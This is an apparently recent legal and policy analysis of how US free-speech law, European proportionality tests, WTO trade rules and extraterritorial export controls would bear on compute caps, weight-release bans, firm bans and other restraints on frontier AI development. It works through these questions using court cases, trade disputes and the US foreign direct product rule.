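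The slogan "code is speech" therefore overstates what these cases decided. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads *Bernstein* as holding only that something can be speech even though it is code.

A February 2026 ruling narrowed the protection further. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that program a 3D printer to make a gun, and the publisher Defense Distributed sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held for the appeals court that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Krause noted that robbing a bank may be the best way to teach bank robbery, but that does not make it speech. Anyone who claims protection has to show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the type of code, who uses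 it to communicate with whom, and how and why they use it.

Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files expressed. It has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argues that the appeals courts now disagree on this question (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). If the justices take the case, their answer could settle much of the free-speech argument about AI models.

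### Whether a model is speech

A model's weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights are therefore almost never anyone's expression. They see a general-purpose model as a tool that its developers build to produce nearly any statement, including many they would reject. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights.

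Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that a model's weights can encode speech even though people can't read them, as the numbers on a music CD do. Developers also choose a model's training text, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would describe the world differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a social media company's selection of other people's posts as expression, even when algorithms carry it out. If choosing training text is also expression, laws aimed at the size or release of language models should face strict scrutiny.

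*Moody* supports this only partly. The court sent the cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted in a separate opinion that an AI tool's own decisions about content would deserve the same protection as a person's. A feed also shows readers the selected posts, whereas a model turns its training text into a general ability to write, program and plan.

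Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, argues that a later stage of training is expressive. Anthropic's staff write a statement of values, called a "constitution", and train Claude to follow it. Özden compares this with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The argument is stronger against an order to change Claude's values than against a limit on compute, because such a limit leaves the company free to choose any values.

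Whether the text a chatbot produces is speech is a separate question. A mother sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold that the chatbot's text was speech and let the case proceed, but she also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

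Users' right to receive AI output may matter more than any right of the machine or its maker. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans may encounter ideas whatever their source, so the government cannot restrict AI output just because no human wrote it. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model intends nothing, so its output is not speech that users could have a right to receive. Precedent does not settle the question. Legal Theory Blog's *Norton on Nonhuman Speakers and the Constitution* (2026) describes an essay in which Helen Norton finds that free-speech law depends on the speaker being human in some areas but not in others. Lensing (2026) reports in *Silicon Speech* that three First Amendment experts were still debating in November how far the Constitution protects AI speech.

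If AI output were never speech, as Atkinson and colleagues argue, the First Amendment would not stop Congress from forbidding chatbots to criticise the president. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein avoid this problem by giving tools for expression some protection, though less than speech itself receives. Under their approach, a court would look at why the government restricted the tool.

### A limit on training compute

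Suppose Congress bans every training run above 10^25 operations for two years, whatever the model is for, and a company planning a larger run sues.

The company might lose at once. Training code instructs chips, and the court in the DVD case said that a programmer's communication with a computer is never protected. A cautious judge might instead assume that the First Amendment applies and see whether the law passes anyway, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Because the limit is the same for a model trained on poems, legal briefs or protein structures, it does not depend on any message. The *O'Brien* test would then apply, which has four conditions:

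1. The Constitution gives the government power to regulate the activity.
2. The law furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The law restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

Congress would easily meet the first condition, since it can regulate interstate commerce and companies train frontier models to sell across the country.

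On the second, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out that the Supreme Court has accepted aims as modest as preventing petty crime. But in a 1994 case on cable television, the court required the government to show that the harm is real and not conjectural. The company would say that nobody has seen a superintelligence and that experts disagree about the danger. Congress would have a stronger case if it cited the danger of cyberattacks, for which July's break-in at Hugging Face is evidence. Courts do accept some prediction, and in *TikTok* the justices let Congress act on the risk that China would take Americans' data, even if it had not yet done so.

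The third condition depends on what Congress says it fears. A model's ability to break into computers is dangerous whatever opinions the model expresses. But if the bill's sponsors complained that chatbots were politically biased or too persuasive, the company could argue that the law was aimed at ideas. The Sanders-Casar bill is slightly vulnerable to this argument because it treats the ability to deceive humans as a warning sign and its September summary mentioned "undermining the U.S. government".

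The fourth condition would be the most contested. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government need not choose the mildest rule available, but it must not burden much more speech than necessary. The company would propose milder measures, such as outside testing or limits on release. Congress could answer that a limit on release would not have prevented July's break-in.

How much expression would the limit prevent? Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of text. Suppose a campaign group wants to teach its views to an existing open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, using a billion tokens, or about 7,500 long books:

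6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

That is about one 24,000th of the limit. Even a new model as large as DeepSeek's V3 would need only about a third of the permitted operations. People could still build models with almost any viewpoint, though not the most capable ones. At MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations, the campaign group's project would still be legal but a new V3 would not, so the government would find it harder to show that it had restricted no more than necessary.

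The company could also object that the threshold singles out a few rich developers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a handful of large newspapers, because a government could use such a tax to punish the press. Congress would reply that it chose the threshold because larger models are more dangerous, and that Minnesota had no comparable reason to single out large newspapers.

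The limit would probably survive *O'Brien*. If a court agreed with Paradis and applied strict scrutiny, the government would have to explain why testing and licensing would not be enough, and it might well lose. Paradis accepts that national security laws sometimes survive even strict scrutiny.

### A ban on publishing weights

The First Amendment objection is stronger against restrictions on publishing weights, because a developer who posts weights online is communicating with the public in a way that a company running its own chips is not. Rozenshtein still thinks the government would usually win, since people use weights to run a model, not to exchange ideas. He allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, and the *O'Brien* test would then apply. A ban might also stop people from using a model at all, much as banning a video game's machine code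 would stop them from playing it.

In 2024, Rozenshtein could answer the second point by noting that most people used chatbots through the cloud and did not need the weights. Many American companies now rely on open-weight models, so a ban would affect many more users, some of whom could not do the same work with a closed model.

Congress would have a better chance of defending a rule based on tests for dangerous abilities than a ban on all open weights. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein imagine a rule under which experts try to make a model design a new biological weapon. If the experts succeed and the developer cannot fix the fault, the developer has to keep the weights private, perhaps for years. The three compare this to a dry-season ban on fires, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

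A rule that requires permission before release also raises the problem of prior restraint. When Maryland required film-makers to get a licence before showing a film, the Supreme Court held in 1965 that the censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Approval schemes for AI usually put the burden of proof on the developer. Under Marcus's preferred wording, a company would have to show "with high assurance" that it could control its system. If weights are speech, a court could find that such a scheme repeats Maryland's mistake of putting that burden on the speaker.

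The government's best answer is that an AI regulator would judge a model's abilities, not its message. In 2002 the Supreme Court let Chicago require permits for large park events without all the safeguards it demands of film censors, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. Mark and Scher expect courts to permit licensing for AI even if the First Amendment applies. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear but recommends building speech protections into any licensing scheme. A regulator could accept deadlines and quick appeals with little difficulty, but accepting the burden of proof would be much harder, because nobody can yet reliably prove that a model is safe or dangerous.

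### A ban on a domestic firm

Two Supreme Court cases show that the strength of a free-speech objection to closing a business depends largely on the reason for the closure. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down an order that closed a newspaper for printing scandalous attacks on officials. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let New York close a bookshop where customers paid for sex. The closure also stopped the shop from selling books, but the state was responding to the prostitution. A court that suspended an AI company because its agents had broken into computers would be much closer to *Arcara*, provided it would treat other companies the same way.

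The Pentagon's actions against Anthropic show how a government can fail this test without any ruling on whether models are speech, because Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon was ordinary speech by people. In a preliminary ruling in March, Judge Lin described the actions as "classic First Amendment retaliation", as quoted in the title of Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026). Lin confirmed in August that the blacklisting had violated the First Amendment, as GigaLaw's *Judge Says U.S. Ban Violated Anthropic's First Amendment Rights* reports. The appeals court in Washington rejected the First Amendment claim.

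If Özden is right about training, the Pentagon's demands raised a second problem, because an order to retrain Claude without its limits would have made Anthropic's staff express values they reject. No court has considered that argument. The Pentagon could reply that it wanted a working product and did not care what the product expressed.

Companies can also object to being made to speak, including under milder policies such as compulsory risk reports. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) calls California an early test case. The state's A.B. 2013 requires developers to describe their training data. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a court found the law likely constitutional because it gives customers information about a product. A report written only for regulators would be harder to defend as consumer information, but the government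 could argue that such a report does not publish anyone's opinion.

### A ban on a foreign firm

As a Chinese company, DeepSeek probably has no First Amendment rights, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations abroad cannot claim them, but Americans who want to use its models can. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing, ruling that even this small obstacle violated the addressee's rights.

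The July order against DeepSeek mostly avoids free-speech objections, because an agency that chooses its own software does not stop citizens from using something else. A ban on private use would raise them. In 2020 a federal judge blocked President Trump's ban on WeChat after users sued. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app, and the judge thought the ban probably restricted more speech than necessary. DeepSeek users would have a weaker case, because they can switch to many other models.

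*TikTok v. Garland* is the government's best precedent. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law because the app collected data on about 170 million Americans, which China could demand. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow, and it did not rely on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what Americans saw.

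The reasoning applies to DeepSeek's own app but not to a downloaded model, which sends nothing to China. To ban private use of the model, the government would need evidence of a different danger, such as a hidden fault. A ban meant to protect Americans from a Chinese model's account of Taiwan or Tiananmen would restrict ideas, and *Lamont* suggests it would fail in court.

### Export controls on technical knowledge

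Requiring a licence to export chips raises almost no free-speech objection, but requiring one to explain how to train a model does. The State Department met this objection when it tried to require a licence for Bernstein's paper. American export rules now largely exempt published research and software, which removes most of the conflict but also lets foreign developers read whatever American researchers publish.

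Some supporters of a global ban would close that gap by restricting research itself. The nearest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to print an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources. A federal judge blocked the article because he thought that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled.

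Mark and Scher think that courts would treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. A paper on a better training method rarely threatens such harm, because somebody would first have to read it, obtain thousands of chips and spend months on training, and governments could intervene at each stage. People who think that superintelligence would kill everyone can reply that the harm would be as irreparable as that of nuclear war, but they would still have to convince a judge that it was immediate.

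The government has more freedom to restrict research it pays for, since it can require secrecy from its own staff and contractors. It might also be able to ban dangerous experiments while leaving people free to write about them, although no court has settled how far the First Amendment protects experiments.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, even inside the United States, from two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer, as The Next Web (2026) reported. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Legion invoked Congress's rule that presidential sanctions may not block "informational materials". But Commerce acted under a different statute, which has no such limit.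 Americans who lost access could still argue that a rule aimed at foreigners had restricted their own speech more than necessary. A directive that gave Anthropic time to build nationality checks would have been easier to defend.

### A law that carries out a treaty

The Senate cannot get round these limits by approving a treaty. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for two American women whom military courts had tried without a jury for killing their husbands, who were servicemen in Britain and Japan. The trials were held under agreements with the host countries, but the leading opinion held that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress from the Constitution. The court applied this principle to speech in 1988, when it struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies in Washington despite the government's argument that international law required it to protect diplomats'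 dignity.

The parts of MIRI's draft that limit compute and count chips would therefore face the same *O'Brien* test as an ordinary law. A treaty might help the government meet the second and fourth conditions, because it would be evidence that many countries considered the danger serious and because a shared limit would achieve more than a national one. The draft's restrictions on research would remain vulnerable.

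The United States could join a global prohibition while reserving the right not to enforce any provision that violates the First Amendment. It did this in 1992 when it ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires countries to ban war propaganda. But China might refuse to restrict its own researchers if Americans could keep publishing.

### The European test

European courts spend less effort deciding whether something is speech and more weighing the restriction. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A government may limit this freedom if the law is clear, the aim is legitimate and the measure is "necessary in a democratic society". To assess proportionality, judges ask whether the measure serves its aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether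 the benefit justifies the harm to expression.

A limit of 10^25 operations would easily meet the first two requirements, since the number is precise and public safety is a legitimate aim. The dispute would be about proportionality, much as it would be under the fourth condition of *O'Brien*. A European judge could also weigh the harm to science directly, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights separately protects the freedom of scientific research. A time limit and exceptions for medical work would strengthen the government's case.

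American and European courts can reach sharply different results on foreign speech. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned the broadcaster RT for spreading propaganda, and the EU's General Court upheld the ban, partly because it was temporary. An American court would probably have applied strict scrutiny to a law with that purpose. In 2015, however, the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated its citizens' rights by blocking all of YouTube, because Turkish law did not authorise blocking a whole site over some of its videos. The European Commission would have clear legal authority to withdraw a model from the market under the AI Act, but it would still have to show that fixing the model was not enough.

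## Trade and extraterritoriality objections to each option

A restraint on AI that domestic courts uphold can still violate a country's commitments to other countries. If it keeps out foreign models or blocks chip exports, other governments can complain that it breaks World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. If it restricts what people abroad may build or sell, their governments can object that it is extraterritorial. Governments can now avoid most WTO rulings, so in both cases retaliation is a bigger risk than losing a legal case.

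### The rules for goods and services

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as chips. It allows tariffs, but Article XI forbids bans and quotas on imports and exports, including those imposed through licences. Article I requires each member to treat all the others alike. The United States requires licences to send advanced chips to China but not to Japan, which conflicts with both articles unless an exception applies. The same is true of its recent bar on imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots, which is seen as targeting China, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026).

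The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services such as paid access to a model over the internet, requires less than the WTO's rules on goods. Members must treat one another's companies alike, but their promises not to limit foreign companies' access or favour their own apply only to the kinds of service each member chose to open. GATS also has no general rule against limiting exports. When an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models in June, governments whose citizens lost access had little basis for a WTO complaint. They would have had a stronger basis if the US had stopped a shipment of chips.

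Both agreements have general exceptions, such as one for measures necessary to protect human life. A government that relies on a general exception must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries or use safety as a pretext for protecting its own industry. The national security exceptions have no such condition, so governments that restrict technology prefer them.

### Who decides what security requires

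Article XXI of GATT lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or other supplies for armed forces, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar exception. Governments disagree about whether "which it considers" means that the member alone decides whether the exception applies, or only whether the action is necessary.

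Members avoided putting this question to a WTO panel until Ukraine complained about Russia in 2016. Russia had stopped many Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and other countries. It argued that a panel could only note that Russia had invoked the security exception, and the United States supported that reading. The WTO panel (2019) disagreed, reasoning that the three situations would not limit the exception if a government could decide for itself whether an emergency existed.

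The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify, however serious. Russia still won, because the United Nations had recognised that the situation in Ukraine involved armed conflict. The panel then let Russia judge which measures were necessary, as long as they had a plausible link to the emergency. Mayer Brown (2019) calls this a "relatively lax standard".

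The United States lost when it relied on the same exception. In December 2022 a WTO panel (2022) found no emergency that could justify American duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* counts four such defeats over those duties that month. Another WTO panel (2022) ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. The US government replied that "we will not cede our judgment or decision-making" on essential security, as Fortune (2022) reported, and kept the requirement.

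In March 2026 the United States proposed an official interpretation of the WTO's security exception that would settle the matter in its favour. *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) would let each member judge both what was necessary and whether an emergency existed, and a panel would only record that the member had invoked the exception. The proposal covers goods, services and intellectual property, and would need the votes of three-quarters of the members, or 125.

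The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in 2024, but it let a country hurt by a security measure claim compensation for lost trade without asking the panel to judge the measure. According to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), it is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this. Such compensation would matter to the Netherlands or South Korea if Chinese security measures hurt their companies. The American interpretation would protect China's restrictions on rare earths as fully as American restrictions on chips.

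Under the current reading, the United States would have trouble defending an AI restraint as an emergency response. Its relations with China are tense, but the two presidents have met three times since May and their governments are negotiating a trade deal. Chips also have military uses, so Washington could rely on the wording about military supplies. A panel would then ask for a close link between the restraint and military supply, which is hard to show for chips that run a shopping site. Trump's decision to sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue weakens the argument further, because taking a share of the revenue does not reduce the security risk of the sale.

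### China's complaint and the missing appeal court

China filed a World Trade Organization complaint about the American chip controls on 12 December 2022, two months after they began, citing the rules on equal treatment and export restrictions, among others. The US Trade Representative's (USTR) case file, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the dispute as pending and records no step beyond the opening consultations. Taiwan asked to join those talks, noting that its companies earned 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, according to a letter from USTR (2023).

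China may have stopped there because winning would have little effect. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the panel's ruling has no force until the appeal is decided. All seven seats on the Appellate Body are vacant, so no appeal can be decided. Members can fill the seats only by consensus, and the United States refuses. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that on 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, asked for the 102nd time to begin appointments.

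The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations that Congress never approved, according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). It also uses the vacancies on that body, which it keeps empty. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reported that in February the United States appealed to it a ruling on American tax credits that had gone in China's favor.

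Some WTO members, including China, the European Union and Japan but not the United States, have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. China could therefore get a final ruling against Dutch or Japanese controls on chipmaking machines and, if the controls stayed, permission to retaliate. This means these US allies face more legal risk than the United States does.

### A worked example: barring foreign models during a pause

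Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the United States bans all work on models that take more than 10^25 operations to train. Americans may keep using the models already on sale. To stop them from moving to newer foreign models, the law also forbids selling them access to any foreign model above the limit that was not on the American market by that date. In June a Chinese company finishes a model as good as the best American one from December. It cannot sell the model in the United States, and China complains to the WTO.

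China would first have to show that the United States had promised to open this market. The United States opened most computer services to foreign companies in the 1990s, before companies sold chatbots. But in 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a Chinese promise about distributing sound recordings covered music sold over the internet, because general words can apply to new technology. A panel would probably read the American promise the same way. It would have more trouble with a model that Americans download, since WTO members have never settled whether downloaded software is a good or a service.

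China would then argue that the law closes the market. Its best precedent is Antigua and Barbuda's case against American bans on internet gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a quota of zero, which GATS forbids in any sector that a country has opened. The United States could answer that it still admits foreign models below the limit, so it has set a safety standard rather than a quota. GATS gives governments more freedom to set standards than quotas. A panel could reasonably rule either way.

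The cut-off date is the weakest part of the law. Chinese models are roughly three to seven months behind American ones, so a Chinese model as capable as December's best American model would normally arrive between March and July, after the date had passed. The law would bar the Chinese model but leave the equally dangerous American one on sale. It would therefore preserve the American lead in the American market, even though it treats both countries' models equally on paper.

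The United States would have to defend that difference under the general exceptions. Protecting life is as important an aim as any, but a panel would also ask how much the bar contributes to it. The bar would cut foreign developers' earnings from American customers and make a dangerous model harder to use in the United States, but it would not stop the developer from training the model or a criminal abroad from using it against American targets. China would propose a milder measure, such as testing each foreign model before sale.

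A necessary measure must also be even-handed. The United States lost the gambling case partly because another American law seemed to let domestic companies take bets on horse races over the internet. It had also banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing boats did not protect sea turtles. The Appellate Body ruled against that ban in 1998, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The United States then offered talks to the rest and accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well, and the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

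These cases suggest how Congress could write a safer law. It would admit any foreign model no more capable than the best American model still on sale. It would exempt countries with a comparable pause, even if their rules differed from American ones, and require the government to offer negotiations to all other countries. American companies would lose some sales to Chinese competitors, but the public would not be exposed to anything more capable than what it already uses.

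A country could also tax foreign AI services. WTO members had long agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, but that agreement has lapsed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A tax could protect domestic companies' income during a pause, but it might still break the promise of equal treatment, and it would keep out only the models it made too expensive.

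China would probably not get a ruling in time to matter. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years for its panel report, and an AI leader that halts may have only 4 to 15 months before its rival catches up. The WTO does not normally award damages for past harm, so the United States could end a one-year pause before the panel reported and face no legal penalty. Antigua won its case and received permission to retaliate, worth $21 million a year, but did not get the market reopened.

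The more immediate harm would be to American buyers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models have handled more than 30% of American companies' usage every week since February, and as much as 46%, according to CNBC figures quoted in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026). Companies could keep the models they had but would lose updates. Intel has already asked for an exemption from the robot ban because it needs foreign machines to make chips and says replacing them would take years.

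### The foreign direct product rule

A trade restriction normally applies at a country's own border, but the foreign direct product rule applies American export law to goods that never enter the United States. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. Because the factory uses American machines and design software, it needs an American licence to ship the chip.

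The rule applies to listed kinds of goods, such as advanced chips, if they are made with American technology or software, or with equipment made using it, and are going to a listed country, buyer or use. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so very few can avoid the rule. A company that ignored it could face heavy penalties and lose access to the American machines, spare parts and software its factories need.

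In 2020 Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, then one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and stopped shipping to it in September, although no Taiwanese law required this. Washington also used the rule in its October 2022 chip controls and its December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea.

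Extraterritorial US export rules can lead to cooperation with allies, as they did with the Netherlands. In 2023 the United States used its rule on foreign goods with American parts to require licences for two older models of ASML's chipmaking machines going to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for those machines, so ASML could apply to it instead of to Washington. When the United States extended a related rule, the foreign direct product rule, to chipmaking machines that December, it exempted the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries, but not Taiwan or South Korea.

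A Dutch licensing requirement is Dutch law, so it is not extraterritorial. But the Dutch government adopted it knowing that the United States could act without Dutch agreement. Legally the Dutch consented, though a critic could fairly say they did so under pressure, and their consent may not last once the pressure ends.

### Europe's and China's versions

| Rule | What ties the foreign company to the country | How the company can avoid the rule | Status in December 2026 |
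|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign direct product rule | It uses American technology, software or equipment | Make the goods without them | In force |
| EU AI Act | It sells a model in Europe, or people in Europe use its AI system's output | Stay out of the European market | In force for general-purpose models |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | It uses Chinese rare earths or the technology for processing them | Buy from other countries, though China refines over 90% of the supply | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

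The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign provider usually has to appoint a representative in Europe whom the authorities can contact. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risks, which its provider must assess and reduce. A laboratory in California may therefore have to change how it develops a model to sell it in Paris.

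The Act's preamble goes further on copyright, saying that providers should respect European copyright rules wherever they train their models, so that nobody gains an advantage by training in a country with weaker ones. Even so, a company that does not want European customers can ignore most of the Act. By contrast, TSMC can't escape American export law by giving up its American customers, because it would still need American machines.

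China copied the American approach in October 2025. Its new rules required a Chinese licence for certain foreign-made goods if listed Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials were to review applications case by case if the goods would help make advanced chips or AI with possible military uses. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that these were the first Chinese rare-earth controls to apply to products made overseas.

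Beijing suspended its new rare earth controls for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, before the part covering foreign-made goods had taken effect. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiate, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also suspended, until 27 January, a ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). All three have military or electronic uses. But China has required export licences for seven other rare earths since April 2025 and never suspended that requirement. It can therefore bring back the wider controls within weeks if it objects to a new American restraint on AI.

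China may soon restrict its models as well. On 16 October it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. Exporters could need permission for models with at least 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). The draft covers deploying such models overseas but not using a model hosted in China over the internet, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). If the draft became law, foreign companies might have to send their data to Chinese servers to use China's largest new models, the danger that led Washington to bar DeepSeek from its agencies.

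### Sovereignty, conflicting duties and retaliation

The sovereignty objection is that people should live under laws made by their own government. The Taiwanese had no vote on whether TSMC could sell to Huawei. Allies have made this objection as strongly as rivals. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies that were American-owned or used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France told their companies to deliver anyway. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned company in the Netherlands to honour its contract because it found that the American ban had no basis in international law. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

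The Dutch company had to break either American law or its contract, and China has since made such conflicts more likely. Rules from 2021 let China's commerce ministry forbid people in China to obey a foreign law that it considers unjustified. The ministry first used this power on 2 May 2026, when it forbade companies to carry out American sanctions against five Chinese oil refineries. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) explains that a bank in China that froze the refineries' money, as the American sanctions require, would now risk a Chinese penalty.

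A Chinese regulation of April 2026 covers any foreign measure, not only sanctions, that Chinese officials consider an improper use of power outside the issuing country's borders. Officials may weigh international law, the measure's connection with the country that issued it, and the harm to Chinese interests, according to White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* (2026). They can put foreigners who promote such measures on a "malicious entity" list and freeze their assets. Chinese companies can sue for their losses. A company facing conflicting Chinese and foreign laws can ask for permission to obey the foreign one, but officials can refuse.

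The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained about the regulation's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion", the South China Morning Post reported. Europe's own blocking law, from 1996, forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. That law lists the measures it covers, so companies can at least tell when it applies.

China soon used its new regulation against Europe. The European Commission was investigating subsidies to Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and reportedly asked Chinese banks for records held in China. On 15 May Beijing forbade anyone in China to help. It could do the same if the Commission demanded a Chinese developer's training records under the AI Act. The developer would then have to defy Beijing or risk losing the European market. A second regulation that spring lets officials punish people who illegally gather information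 about Chinese supply chains. It might apply to researchers who trace smuggled chips, and hidden clusters would then be harder to find.

Private lawsuits add to the pressure. In February and March a Chinese energy company sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million because the banks had withheld a payment to comply with American sanctions. Both cases are pending. If the company wins, a Chinese cloud provider that could not get chips might sue the Chinese subsidiary of a supplier that obeyed the foreign direct product rule.

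Governments can also retaliate without going to court, in days rather than the years a WTO panel would take. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared that the company would move production abroad. By Nexperia's account, China blocked exports of some of the company's finished chips on 4 October, which worried European carmakers. In November the Dutch government suspended its order, citing progress in talks with Beijing.

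A WTO panel has also ruled against the tariffs China imposed in response to the American steel duties. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, may have explained in September why both governments break these rules. According to Stan, Liu argued that once people say AI decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If governments believe that, they will treat nearly every trade dispute over AI as a matter of security.

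### The defence that harm crosses borders

A government that restrains foreign AI can reply that the danger would not stay abroad. International law partly supports this argument. In an arbitration that ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter caused in Washington State. The arbitrators held that no country may let people use its territory to cause serious harm of this kind in another. Since 1945, American courts have applied competition law to foreign companies whose agreements were meant to affect the American market and did. European courts have accepted a similar principle for effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

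The argument fits some AI risks better than others. If agents trained in one country break into computers in another, the victim can show logs and damage, as Washington's farmers could show dead crops. The argument is much harder to make about a model that has not been built and might one day escape control, because the smelter arbitrators required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and no government has that for superintelligence. People who expect extinction will answer that such evidence would come too late, but other governments won't accept that as a reason to obey foreign law unless they share the fear.

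The defence is also available to every country. If the United States may regulate a Beijing laboratory because its model could harm Americans, China may regulate OpenAI for the same reason. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that China already says it can apply its law to conduct abroad that has a sufficient connection with China. The United States would not accept Chinese limits on American training runs. Because neither country will accept this kind of regulation from the other, the principle is a better argument for a treaty than for acting alone.

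International law gives countries some freedom to make rules about conduct abroad, but even a government with a good claim needs the other country's permission before its officials can carry out inspections or arrests there. Canada paid for the damage from the Trail smelter because Canada and the United States had agreed beforehand to arbitration.

### What agreement would change for each option

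| Option | Objections that agreement would remove | Objections that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| National pause | Complaints about barred models, from countries that adopt the same limit | Complaints from countries that do not pause |
| Allied controls | Allies' complaints that American law governs their companies | China's trade complaint and its power to retaliate |
| Firm-specific ban | Few, because the company's government will seldom agree | Discrimination, and pressure on suppliers in other countries |
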